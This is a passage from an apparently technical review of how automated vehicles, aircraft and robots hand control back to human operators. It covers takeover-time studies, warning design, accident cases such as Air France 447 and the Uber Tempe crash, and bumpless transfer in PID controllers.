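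*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), reports that older drivers who were reading when the request came took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Suppose their takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side, as response times usually do. Suppose also that a driver needs four seconds after the first input to get round an obstacle, the shortest acceptable interval in another experiment in the review. The next table shows how many drivers would be too late.

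| Time budget | No input before the time runs out | Less than 4 s left after the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 8% | 76% |
| 10 s | 1.2% | 16% |
| 15 s | 0.06% | 0.6% |

With a budget of 7 seconds, three-quarters of these drivers would have too little time for the manoeuvre, even though the average is only 4.33 seconds. The calculation is probably somewhat pessimistic for the shorter budgets, because these drivers were under little time pressure and would hurry if they had to. Even so, a budget that is too short 0.6 per cent of the time would be too short in 6,000 of every million takeovers.

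The way a car asks its driver to take over can delay the slowest responses far more than it changes the average response time. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which some drivers were slow to notice a purely visual request. The slowest 5 per cent took more than 20.1 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds in the other condition.

The published averages also leave out participants who never reacted, because they had no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their results cannot show how long a safe time budget should be. Accidents may come from rare extremes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, that no simulator study is large enough to measure. The manufacturer or regulator that sets the budget has to assume that some drivers will not respond at all, so the car needs a minimal risk condition that it can reach without them.

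### Taking over quickly and taking over well

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, which many researchers define as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver who swerves into the next lane without looking may therefore have a very short takeover time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because people react fastest in emergencies. In several experiments, drivers braked or steered quickly but violently when they had little time or a heavy mental workload.

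Researchers therefore also measure takeover quality, which is how safely and smoothly the person controls the machine after taking over. Typical measures are the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and the minimum time to collision, which is how close the car came to hitting something, in seconds. Liang and colleagues' review found 38 such measures and no agreed standard. The measures can conflict. For example, a driver who brakes as hard as possible keeps a long time to collision with the car ahead, but may alarm the passengers and surprise the driver behind.

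The quality of a takeover can get worse even when takeover time does not. In one experiment that Jarosch and colleagues describe, drivers who had been watching a video or reading the news took over as quickly as drivers with no task, but steered less well. Two experiments in Liang and colleagues' review compared time budgets of about 4 and 7 seconds. Average takeover time hardly changed, but both sets of researchers recommended the longer budget. Liang and colleagues also cite a 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues, which found that the time budget strongly affects both the takeover and its outcome.

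Controlling a machine after a takeover is especially difficult if it failed silently, without a request. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a request made drivers about 0.6 seconds faster when conditions with and without one were compared within the same experiments. Across all conditions, the average takeover time was shorter in the 34 without a request (2.40 seconds) than in the rest (2.75 seconds), but nearly all of those 34 involved level 2 cars, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road already.

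These experiments also timed people from a visible event, but many real faults have no such event. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is too late to control. Suppose a tracked robot has a bearing that is slowly seizing. The software gives that track more power to keep the robot straight, so the operator sees it driving normally. When the motor reaches its limit, the operator has to take over a robot that pulls hard to the left for no obvious reason. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and should also monitor unusual changes in what they control. This robot could report the growing difference in power between its tracks long before it needed help.

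### Fitting the time budget to the driver

For years, many experiments used a time budget of 7 seconds, following a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, even though drivers in that study still had low situation awareness with this budget. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers of its level 3 cars 10 seconds. The budgets recommended in the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the task, the traffic and what the researchers counted as a good outcome.

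The review proposes an adaptive time budget instead:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer,

where the buffer is the time left to act after the driver has regained control. Across the budgets that earlier researchers recommended, drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average to take over and had a buffer of 6 seconds. On these figures, most of a good time budget is for driving round the obstacle, and speeding up the driver's first reaction by half a second would help only a little.

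The same group studied the buffer directly in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). They put 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. The participants did a memory task until the car beeped and displayed a request to take over, 7 seconds before it would hit an obstacle. They then had to change lanes. Everyone did this nine times, once for each combination of three memory task difficulties and three traffic densities. After each takeover, they rated their performance and the risk, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

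No drivers crashed. Heavier traffic made them brake harder, steer more sharply and feel less safe, while harder memory tasks had weaker effects. Drivers did best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. Most wanted more than 7 seconds in total, and those who took longer to respond wanted the most. The preferred total was about 6.1 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time, so a driver who took 4 seconds to take over would have wanted about 9.5 seconds.

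The researchers turned this into a rule. If the car predicts a takeover time of up to 3 seconds, it adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds, and otherwise it adds 5.30 seconds. The resulting time budgets differed from the participants' preferences by 13 per cent less, on average, than a fixed budget of 7 seconds did.

This is weaker support for adaptive budgets than it appears. Every participant had the same 7 seconds, so the drivers with long buffers were the ones who reacted quickly. Quick drivers may also be better at changing lanes, in which case giving slow drivers a longer buffer would help them less than the results suggest. Since most people wanted more than 7 seconds, a longer fixed budget might have matched their preferences about as well as the adaptive one. The rule also has an odd jump in the middle, giving 9.35 seconds to a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds but only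 8.40 to a slower driver at 3.1 seconds. Nobody has yet driven with the rule, as the participants only stated what they would have preferred.

Liang and colleagues also argue that a time budget can be too long, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They draw this as a curve that rises, peaks and then gently falls, but the curve is a hypothesis and its exact shape is unknown. In one experiment, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Asking a little too early therefore seems much less risky than asking too late, at least if the car makes clear why it is asking. The larger obstacle is that to give 15 seconds' notice at 100 km/h, a car must detect the problem from more than 400 metres away.

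### Do simulator results hold on the road?

Almost all these figures come from people who knew they were in an experiment about takeovers. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, only five used a real car, and in 92 the same people went through several conditions. Drivers were about a second faster the second time, and about half a second faster when they could tell a request was coming. In the experiment with 57 participants, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the car started driving itself, far too soon for the loss of attention Bainbridge described, which takes about half an hour. Nor had any participant experienced months of trouble-free journeys. This suggests that real drivers will be slower than simulator drivers.

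People may, however, take over faster outside a simulator, because nobody gets hurt in a simulator and participants have less reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues consider simulator studies more trustworthy for showing whether a factor makes takeovers faster or slower than for measuring exact times.

Road experiments also suggest that people take over more slowly when they are holding something or have turned away from the road. Jarosch and colleagues describe a study by Marberger and colleagues in which participants rode in a real car on public roads. They believed the car was driving itself, but a person was secretly driving it, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". When the car asked them to take over in calm traffic, people playing Tetris on a mounted screen took 3.5 seconds on average to switch off the automation, while people reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds. This 1.5-second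 difference is close to the 1.33 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found for handheld devices. Participants who had turned round to search for an object in a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for those who had stayed facing forwards.

These results also support a rule that drivers should use a mounted screen rather than hold a phone. Most of the people who wrote the Jarosch review worked for BMW, Daimler, Opel or Bosch, companies with an interest in letting drivers use built-in screens, but the experiments support the same conclusion.

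A larger set of road data gives much shorter times. Favarò and colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues, in their review, calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from them. Manufacturers usually test their cars with trained drivers whose job is to watch for trouble, so this figure is probably close to the best that people can do, and it would be a poor basis for deciding how much time to give someone who is reading.

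The objection about complacency therefore remains unanswered. The road experiments show that people with occupied hands take over more slowly outside the simulator too, but not how quickly an ordinary owner takes over after a year with hardly any takeover requests. Measuring that would require recordings from many privately owned cars, including the cases in which the driver did nothing.

### People taking over from other robots

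There is much less evidence about robots other than cars. Bainbridge's examples came from process plants and flight decks, and Endsley's experiments did not depend on a car's controls, so people can evidently lose track of what many kinds of machine are doing. But the takeover times in seconds come from studies of driving, and they may not apply to other robots, because a driver can look up and see the whole road and uses controls that have been familiar for years.

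An operator at a console may already have both hands on the controls, which saves a second or two, but they first have to work out from a camera picture where the robot is. A drone pilot has to think in three dimensions, and if the drone is facing the pilot, pushing the stick left moves it to the pilot's right. An operator who supervises several robots also has to remember what each one was doing.

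The research on when a robot should ask for help does not fill this gap, because the Electric Elves' users answered questions about meetings and the operator in the Flip-Team simulation was a computer program.

A company that runs delivery robots would therefore do better to measure its own operators' response times than to rely on the 2.72-second figure from driving research. It should test operators without warning, late in an uneventful shift, and record the slowest responses and any failures to respond as well as the average. It should also record what the operator did next, since someone can grab the joystick quickly without knowing where the robot is.

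Bainbridge advised automatically shutting down processes when this is simple and cheap, much as a ground robot goes to a safe state. When a process has to keep running, practised responses can give the operator time to work out what is wrong. If a failure leaves only seconds to act and its consequences are unacceptable, she wrote, the machine must respond by itself, and it should not be built if it cannot do so reliably.

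### Keeping people in practice

More time does not restore a skill that has faded from lack of practice. Suppose an operator supervises ten robots and each needs help once a week. The operator takes over about ten times a week and stays in practice. If better software makes the robots ten times more reliable, the operator takes over about once a week, and probably in harder cases, because the software now handles the easy ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

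She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

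Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that engineers have long treated variation in how people work as a defect to remove through training, procedures and automation, although systems often keep working only because people depart from the plan. This is compatible with the driving research, where a safe time budget is hard to set because people vary in how quickly they respond. A designer has to allow for those differences in timing even when the reason for calling a person is that they may do something the plan did not include.

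Zhang and colleagues also recommend preparing and training drivers over inventing new kinds of takeover request, which they expect to save little time. Their best evidence is that drivers took over one second faster the second time. However, the second takeover often came in the same session, when drivers also knew what to expect, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain after six months without a request.

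## How a robot should warn before it hands over

Even a quick takeover may not help if the robot gives no sign of a growing problem until it hands over control. An operator warned a minute earlier that the robot is close to its limits can find the right display and be ready at the controls before having to act.

### Silent compensation

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how an autopilot can hide a problem. Suppose ice builds up on one wing of an airliner. The aircraft starts to roll, and the autopilot turns the control wheel the other way to keep the wings level. As the ice thickens, the autopilot applies more correction, until it reaches the limit of what it can apply and disconnects. The pilots then take over a badly unbalanced aircraft just as it loses the correction that was holding it level.

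Bainbridge had already observed that automatic control can hide faults by compensating for them. If ice forces the autopilot to turn the control wheel two more degrees every minute, the wheel will have turned 40 degrees after 20 minutes while the bank angle stays at zero. The pilots can see the problem only in how much the autopilot is correcting. A human pilot would probably mention the extra effort, or a colleague would notice it and ask.

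Silent compensation often leads to what Woods and Sarter call an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. In their studies, crews seldom discovered the misunderstanding from the displays. They usually noticed it when the aircraft behaved oddly, for instance by flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, which could leave too little time to recover. The risk is greatest when three conditions coincide:

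- the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the crew
- the crew's understanding of how it works has gaps
- it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Woods and Sarter wanted displays to indicate when the automation is having trouble, when it is taking extreme action or nearing the limit of its authority, and when two agents are competing for the same control surface, as pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX and a protective function later did. The feedback should escalate in stages, because designers often set the threshold for a simple alarm too early or too late. It should also not be constant. A sound that played whenever the autopilot adjusted the trim would mostly report normal operation, and pilots would want to silence it when they were busiest.

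Woods and Sarter based their account of what goes wrong on simulator studies, surveys and incident records. Their proposals for feedback were design targets, and they did not define an "extreme" action or say how noticeable each signal should be.

### Comair Flight 3272

On 9 January 1997 a twin-propeller Embraer operated by Comair crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the accident in *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998). A thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the aircraft. According to the findings reproduced in the FAA's *Comair Findings*, the pilots had not switched on the de-icing boots on the front edges of the wings, probably because they did not notice any significant ice.

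*Air Crash Investigation Calls for Change in Anti-Icing Procedures*, an early Los Angeles Times account of the investigation, describes an aircraft turning left at 4,000 feet on autopilot. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to limit the bank to 20 degrees, but the bank kept increasing. The crew added power, but the bank still reached 45 degrees. The autopilot then disconnected, and an alarm warned of a stall. The control wheel swung from right to left, and the aircraft rolled to 140 degrees, nearly upside down.

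This closely matches the pattern that Woods and Sarter described. The autopilot was steering against the roll until it disconnected. The NTSB's findings list the disconnection, the ice and uneven engine power as causes of the roll. The crew had evidently noticed a problem by the time they added power, but the stall alarm sounded only as the autopilot disconnected.

Besides a better display, higher minimum speeds for icing conditions could have helped. Flying faster would have left a larger safety margin even if the pilots had never learned about the ice. The NTSB put much of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not required adequate minimum speeds for those conditions.

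*Icing and Autopilot related Incidents*, from the aviation news service AIN, describes a similar, later incident in 2001. The autopilot of another Comair Embraer kept trimming the nose up as the aircraft slowed in icing conditions, then suddenly disconnected. The aircraft descended from 17,000 to 10,000 feet. After another similar incident in 2006, in which a Saab 340 lost 5,000 feet, the NTSB recommended that turboprop pilots fly by hand in icing conditions, except during brief periods of high workload. Pilots flying by hand can feel the extra force needed on the controls, which they would not feel if the autopilot were applying it.

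The FAA chose a different remedy for the Mitsubishi MU-2. It required a device that disconnects the autopilot before the aircraft stalls, according to AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009). This gives the pilot more room to recover, but the handover is still sudden.

### Air France Flight 447

An Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May 2009. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the final report by BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two. When the speed readings no longer matched, the autopilot disconnected, and then the autothrust, which controls engine power, did too.

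After the speeds disagreed, the computers also switched the aircraft to a different control law, the set of software rules that turns movements of a pilot's sidestick into movements of the control surfaces. The A330's normal law includes envelope protection, which prevents a stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The alternate law replaces the protection against stalling with a warning. The aircraft also responded differently when the pilot moved the stick sideways.

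The table gives the sequence from the moment the autopilot disconnected.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects with a visual and a sound warning. One co-pilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose. |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and mentions the alternate law. |
| 31 s | The speed on the left-hand display is valid again. |
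| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| 1 min 32 s | The other co-pilot takes control, but the first takes it back almost at once without saying so. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. Seconds later the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stops. |
| 4 min 12 s | Warnings about the approaching surface begin. |
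| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end. |

Everyone on board died. The engines had worked normally throughout, and the control surfaces had followed the pilots' inputs.

The crew received a lot of information but little explanation. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no fault message clearly reported this, and the messages instead listed consequences such as the loss of autothrust and the change of control law. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the crew to think the main danger was flying too fast. An alert tone also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

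The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show pilots where to steer, disappeared and came back several times. Just before the long stall warning, it reappeared and indicated a slight climb. BEA thinks this probably influenced the pilot flying. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning.

The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the software treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was deeply stalled. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. On at least two occasions the pilot responded by wrongly raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

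All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for automation surprise were present. The aircraft changed its control law and brought back the flight director without crew instruction. The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft could not stall. The crew received poor feedback about what had failed.

But silent compensation does not explain this accident, because the first speed disturbances came about one second before the autopilot disconnected. A warning that escalated with the autopilot's effort would not have helped, since there was no gradual build-up to report. The crew needed a clear statement that the airspeed readings were unreliable, which would have pointed them to a procedure based on pitch and thrust.

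Such a message might still not have saved the aircraft. BEA also attributed the accident to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, the crew's surprise and the breakdown of cooperation between the co-pilots. However, the problem affected other crews too. In the earlier incidents BEA studied, almost all the crews that heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant.

### Late warnings on the road

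An Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not work out that she was crossing the road.

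The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard. The warning to the driver sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking at her phone and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The software had shown signs of trouble well before then by repeatedly changing its classification of an object ahead. A warning four seconds before impact would have given the driver more time than the average takeover took in Zhang and colleagues' data. But before using such changes to trigger a warning, Uber would have had to find out how often they happened harmlessly.

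In 2022, NHTSA reported a similar lack of notice in 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, which is far too late for a useful takeover. This does not establish why Autopilot disengaged, and the drivers were supposed to be watching the road. In the crashes for which NHTSA had video, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for about eight seconds on average. But if the car steers normally for seven of those seconds, an inattentive driver has no reason to look up.

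Sometimes the machine never detects the danger. Breaking Defense describes an earlier fatal Tesla crash in which the car apparently could not distinguish a white lorry trailer from the bright sky, so it didn't brake. A warning based on the car's assessment of danger would have failed too.

### Experiments with vibration and staged warnings

*Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of warnings in real cars on test tracks. In the first experiment, 25 people sat in a level 2 car and did tasks such as writing an email on a tablet. Each received 18 requests to take control. Some requests came as a light alone, and others as a light and a vibrating seat.

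Drivers regained control in 1.3 seconds on average when the seat vibrated, compared with 4.8 seconds when they had only the light. Without vibration, they took 6.3 seconds when the light was yellow (cautionary) and 2.9 seconds when it was red (urgent), and some missed the yellow light entirely. People looking at a tablet can easily miss a light of either color. With vibration, drivers responded to the cautionary warning as quickly as to the urgent one.

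The second experiment, with 56 people, included unexpected drifts out of the lane. When there was no warning, the experimenter had to tell 23 of 49 drivers to take control. When a light and vibration warned them, the experimenter had to tell only one of 54.

Blanco and colleagues then compared staged and single warnings in an experiment with 25 participants, using a car that simulated level 3 automation. The staged warning began with a tone, a message to prepare for manual control and a countdown. Next came a spoken request to switch off the automation, then more urgent sounds and lights, and finally braking. The single warning told drivers to take control immediately, while the car started to brake. The table gives the average times to regain control.

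| Warning | Average time |
|---|---|
| Staged, no obstacle | 17.0 s |
| Single urgent warning, no obstacle | 2.3 s |
| Single urgent warning, box in the road | 2.1 s |

Taking longer did not make the staged warning worse, since its first message asked drivers to prepare and the countdown showed that they had time. All of them took control before the third stage. But the results show that a staged warning needs a lot of time. The standard error of 1.2 seconds implies a standard deviation of roughly 6 seconds for a group of this size, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would take about 29 seconds. A machine with only 10 seconds left should go straight to the urgent warning.

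These experiments measured how quickly drivers took control, which is only part of the benefit of an early warning. They did not show whether drivers who had 17 seconds to prepare understood the road better than those who responded in 2.3 seconds. Participants had already watched a video of the staged warning, so they knew more urgent stages would follow.

Other studies support warnings that use more than one sense and explain the situation. In *Designing An Informative Interface for Transfer of Control*, 42 people drove with one of three dashboard designs. Combining visual and sound feedback made drivers more aware of the situation, and information about the shape of the road also helped them take back control. In a driving simulation, Umpaipant (2024) found that alerts adapted to the driver's mental state improved response times and takeovers, especially when drivers were highly distracted.

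*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* followed 120 drivers who each borrowed a level 2 car for four weeks and drove it on public roads. The drivers were receptive to requests to intervene, and none of the requests was associated with a crash or near-crash. This is reassuring about ordinary requests, but four weeks gives drivers little time to become complacent.

### Earlier warnings and false alarms

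Earlier warnings bring more false alarms, and people may start to ignore them. Air France 447 shows that people can also come to distrust accurate alarms. On the A330 in alternate law, turbulence at cruising altitude can briefly push the angle of attack past the stall warning's threshold. The alarm is then correct, but the pilots only need to keep speed, pitch and thrust steady. Crews had therefore learned to doubt an alarm that they were supposed to act on immediately in a real stall.

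Staged warnings can reduce the trade-off between false alarms and late warnings by using one signal when the robot is working unusually hard and another when the operator needs to take control. Suppose a delivery robot's motors exceed 70 per cent of their power limit 200 times a month. In 20 cases a part is failing, and in the other 180 the robot is climbing a kerb or crossing wet grass. A loud alarm at 70 per cent would produce 180 false alarms. An alarm at 95 per cent might produce only 10 false alarms, but it could leave the operator just a few seconds to respond.

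With a staged warning, at 70 per cent the robot briefly vibrates the operator's joystick and displays its motor power, and at 95 per cent it sounds the alarm. The operator still hears only 10 false alarms and gets earlier notice of all 20 real faults. However, the operator also looks at the screen unnecessarily 180 times, which takes six minutes a month at two seconds per glance.

The first signal also does not damage the operator's trust, because it reports a fact rather than a prediction. The motors are using 70 per cent of their power, even if the cause is only wet grass. An operator who sees the figure fall again has learned something about how the robot handles the ground, whereas after a false "take control" alarm the operator learns to wait before responding to the next one.

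A robot's warning works only if people notice the first signal without finding it a nuisance. The yellow light that Blanco and colleagues tested was too easy to miss, but they warned that adding sound or vibration makes annoyance more likely. In their second experiment, the car also prompted some drivers who had stopped watching the road, and they took an average of 2.4 seconds to respond in the first hour and 3.0 seconds in the third. An operator who receives prompts all day for months may slow down much more, so a company should keep measuring responses after deploying the robots.

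False alarms are also a poor reason to delay an urgent warning when the machine can warn without acting. Uber's one-second pause prevented unnecessary hard braking, which can cause a crash. A sound or vibration at the start of that second would not have created that risk, although most drivers would still have needed more than one second to respond.

### What the warning should contain

The robot should name the fault before listing its consequences. On Air France 447, "airspeed readings disagree" would have been more useful than a list of the functions that had stopped working. If the robot cannot identify the cause, it can still report what it has measured. For example, the tracked robot with the seizing bearing could report the difference in power between its tracks.

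The operator also needs to know how long remains. For a problem that grows steadily, the robot can estimate this as

time remaining = (limit − present effort) / rate of increase.

If that robot's left-hand motor is at 70 per cent of its limit and rising by 2 percentage points a minute, it will reach the limit in 15 minutes. At 20 points a minute, it will reach the limit in 90 seconds. An alarm fixed at 90 per cent would leave five minutes in the first case and 30 seconds in the second. It is therefore better to base the warning on the time remaining than on the level of effort. The estimate will be rough when the effort fluctuates, and it is useless for a sudden failure such as a blocked speed probe. In that case, the robot should report that the time is unknown and ask for help at once.

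A countdown should end before the failure. Drivers in Blanco and colleagues' study used much of the countdown before taking over, and if a robot's countdown ended at the failure, an operator who did the same would take over just as the motor reached its limit. If the operator needs three minutes to understand the situation and drive the robot somewhere safe, a robot with 15 minutes left should ask the operator to take control within 12.

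Finally, the robot should say in its warning what it will do if nobody answers. Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that designers hand control back to a person when they don't know how to do something, even if that person may have no chance of succeeding. He wanted the machine to return tasks only after confirming that the person is ready. Until then, the machine needs its own plan. Blanco and colleagues' car, for example, started braking in the last stage of its warning.

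The tracked robot's full message could be: "Left motor at 70 per cent of its limit and rising. Take control within 12 minutes, or the robot will stop on the stairs." An operator who knows that rescuers need those stairs can then send the robot to stop somewhere else while it can still drive there.

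## How control passes without a jolt

Even when an operator has answered the robot's warning and is ready to drive, the robot may jerk as control switches. At that moment, the motors stop following the robot's commands and start following the operator's. If the two sets of commands differ, the robot's motion changes abruptly, and the operator must first correct a disturbance that the handover caused.

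Process plants often switch between manual and automatic control, and their engineers prevent jolts with a standard method called bumpless transfer. *Implementation*, a chapter of Åström and Hägglund's textbook on industrial controllers, defines it as making the outputs of the two controllers coincide at the time of switching. The textbook case is a person returning control to a machine, as an operator does after steering a robot out of trouble. This is easier than handing control to a person, because software can reset a number in its own memory but not the position of a person's hand.

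### Returning control to the machine

Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, quote a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. It found that 97 per cent of the regulatory controllers used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, and many such controllers leave out the derivative part. A proportional-integral controller calculates its command as

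u = K·e + I,

where e is the error (the target minus the measured value), K is a constant, and I is the integral, a running total of past errors. The first term reacts to the present error, and the second keeps changing for as long as an error lasts. A robot arm that holds up a weight needs the second term. With only the first, the arm would sag until the error was large enough to produce the necessary torque.

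Suppose an operator is controlling one joint of such an arm by hand, holding the motor torque at 5 newton metres (N·m) while the joint rests 4 degrees below the robot's target. With K at 0.5 N·m per degree, the first term is 2 N·m. If the stored integral is 12 N·m when the operator switches back to automatic, the torque jumps from 5 to 14 N·m and the arm jerks upwards. If the software resets the integral to 3 N·m before the switch, the torque stays at 5 N·m.

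The integral could reach 12 N·m because the controller's software kept running while the operator had control. The software continued to add to the integral in response to an error it could not correct, a problem engineers call windup. If it adds 0.1 N·m per second for each degree of error, a 4-degree error raises the integral by 0.4 N·m per second, from 3 to 12 N·m in 22.5 seconds.

Windup can also happen without a handover. A motor that can supply only 10 N·m may push against a jammed load while the integral keeps growing, and the arm then overshoots when the jam clears. Sala (2023), in lecture notes from the Universitat Politècnica de València, treats both cases, and that of controllers that an override scheme switches in and out, as one problem. The integral of the primary controller in a Simplex system could therefore wind up while the backup controller is in charge, and the machine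 may then jolt when the primary controller returns.

A controller can avoid windup by tracking the command that is actually in force. In Sala's version, the integral changes at the rate

dI/dt = Kᵢ·e + Kₜ·(u_actual − u),

where u_actual is the command the machine is receiving, u is the one the controller would give, and Kᵢ and Kₜ are constants. The last term pulls the controller's output towards the operator's. In the arm example, Kᵢ is 0.1. If Kₜ is 2 per second, the output settles at 5.2 N·m, where the two terms cancel. The operator can then switch back at any time with a jump of 0.2 N·m instead of 9. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a commercial controller that works backwards from the manual command to find the integral it needs.

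More complex controllers have more internal values to set. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes a turbine that switches between two controllers as the wind changes. At each switch, the software sets the incoming controller's internal state so that the past inputs and outputs that would have produced it match the real ones as closely as possible. A learned policy that relies on a memory of recent movements would probably need similar preparation.

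Matching the commands removes the jump, but the machine's target may still differ from the operator's. In the arm example, the error is still 4 degrees after the switch, so the integral starts growing again and the arm soon climbs towards its old target. That is dangerous if the operator had lowered the arm to avoid a pipe. *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer* quotes an engineer, Brian Hrankowsky, who has seen two definitions in his plants. The definition he says accounts for 99 per cent of uses also sets the target to the current measured value. The arm would then stay where the operator left it until someone gave it a new target. A robot that has to resume a route can't drop its target, but it can wait for the operator to confirm that the old route is still safe.

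### When the stick is in the wrong place

Conversely, the machine may be giving a strong command while the person's joystick is at rest. Suppose an autopilot holds a drone in place in a steady crosswind by banking it 12 degrees into the wind. The pilot's stick is centred, and a centred stick commands level flight. If the pilot takes over without moving the stick, the drone levels off and the wind accelerates it sideways at about 2 m/s². It drifts about 1 m after one second and 4 m after two, which may be far enough to hit the mast it was inspecting.

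Operators in process plants typically raise or lower the controller's output with buttons, which have no resting position that could conflict with the current output. According to *Implementation*, the manual unit can track the automatic controller, so the operator's first press makes a small change to the present command. A joystick could work in the same way, but letting go of it would then leave the last command in force. A ground robot is usually safer if letting go of the joystick stops it.

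A motor can move the stick to match the autopilot's command, so the pilot's hand starts in the right place when taking over. A pilot resting a hand on the stick can also feel how much control the autopilot is applying. But someone has to be holding the stick firmly when the motor disengages. On Comair Flight 3272, the control wheel moved with the autopilot and still swung from right to left when the autopilot disconnected.

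The person can also line up the controls before engaging them. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) describe a robot they built this way to join pipes in large scientific facilities. The arm does the job in six steps, and the operator approves each one before the next begins. If something goes wrong, the operator can stop the arm and take over with a haptic stylus, a pen-like control that transmits the forces at the tool to the operator's hand. The software first brings the arm to a safe state, and the operator engages the stylus once it points the same way as the bolt driver. The controller also ignores any requested position that is too far from the arm's current one.

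Pagliara and colleagues ran 20 trials in which the bolt driver was treated as having failed and one experienced operator tightened the bolt by moving the whole arm. The operator took 3 to 10 seconds to get from stopping the robot to effective manual control, and completed the job in 19 trials. In the other, the arm collided with itself, which the operator had not noticed.

These times exclude the time an operator needs to notice a fault, and the manual work was planned. A less experienced operator would probably be slower. The delay matters little in this task, since operators at the JET fusion experiment took a median of 163 to 240 seconds per bolt by remote control, depending on experience. Even a three-second delay would have been too long for the drone in the crosswind. Pagliara and colleagues say that automatic alignment would shorten the handover, but it would need better hardware and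 add another part that could fail.

### Fading from one controller to the other

A machine that can't stop can blend the two commands for a few seconds instead:

u = (1 − α)·u_robot + α·u_human,

where α rises from 0, when the robot has full control, to 1, when the person does. Suppose the drone takes four seconds over this. If the pilot leaves the stick centred, the commanded bank falls by 3 degrees per second instead of dropping by 12 degrees at once. If the pilot starts moving the stick after one second and reaches 12 degrees a second later, the commanded bank never falls below 9 degrees.

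Fading out automatic control on a fixed schedule works only if the person is ready when the fade ends. If the pilot never touches the stick, blending only delays the drift. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) describes an experiment in which 26 people took over steering from an automated car, either through a simple fade-out of the autopilot's steering force or through a two-phase method. The researchers separately recorded how much authority the driver was allowed and how much the driver was intervening. A car that measures both could keep steering until the driver is actually steering.

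Averaging can also turn two good commands into a bad one. If a tree is ahead and the robot steers 20 degrees left while the person steers 20 degrees right, an α of 0.5 sends the machine into the tree. Banik and Hovakimyan object to blending for other reasons. It requires constant input from the person, relies on accurate guesses about what the person wants, and often uses rules designers hand-tuned for one task.

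### Two pairs of hands on one wheel

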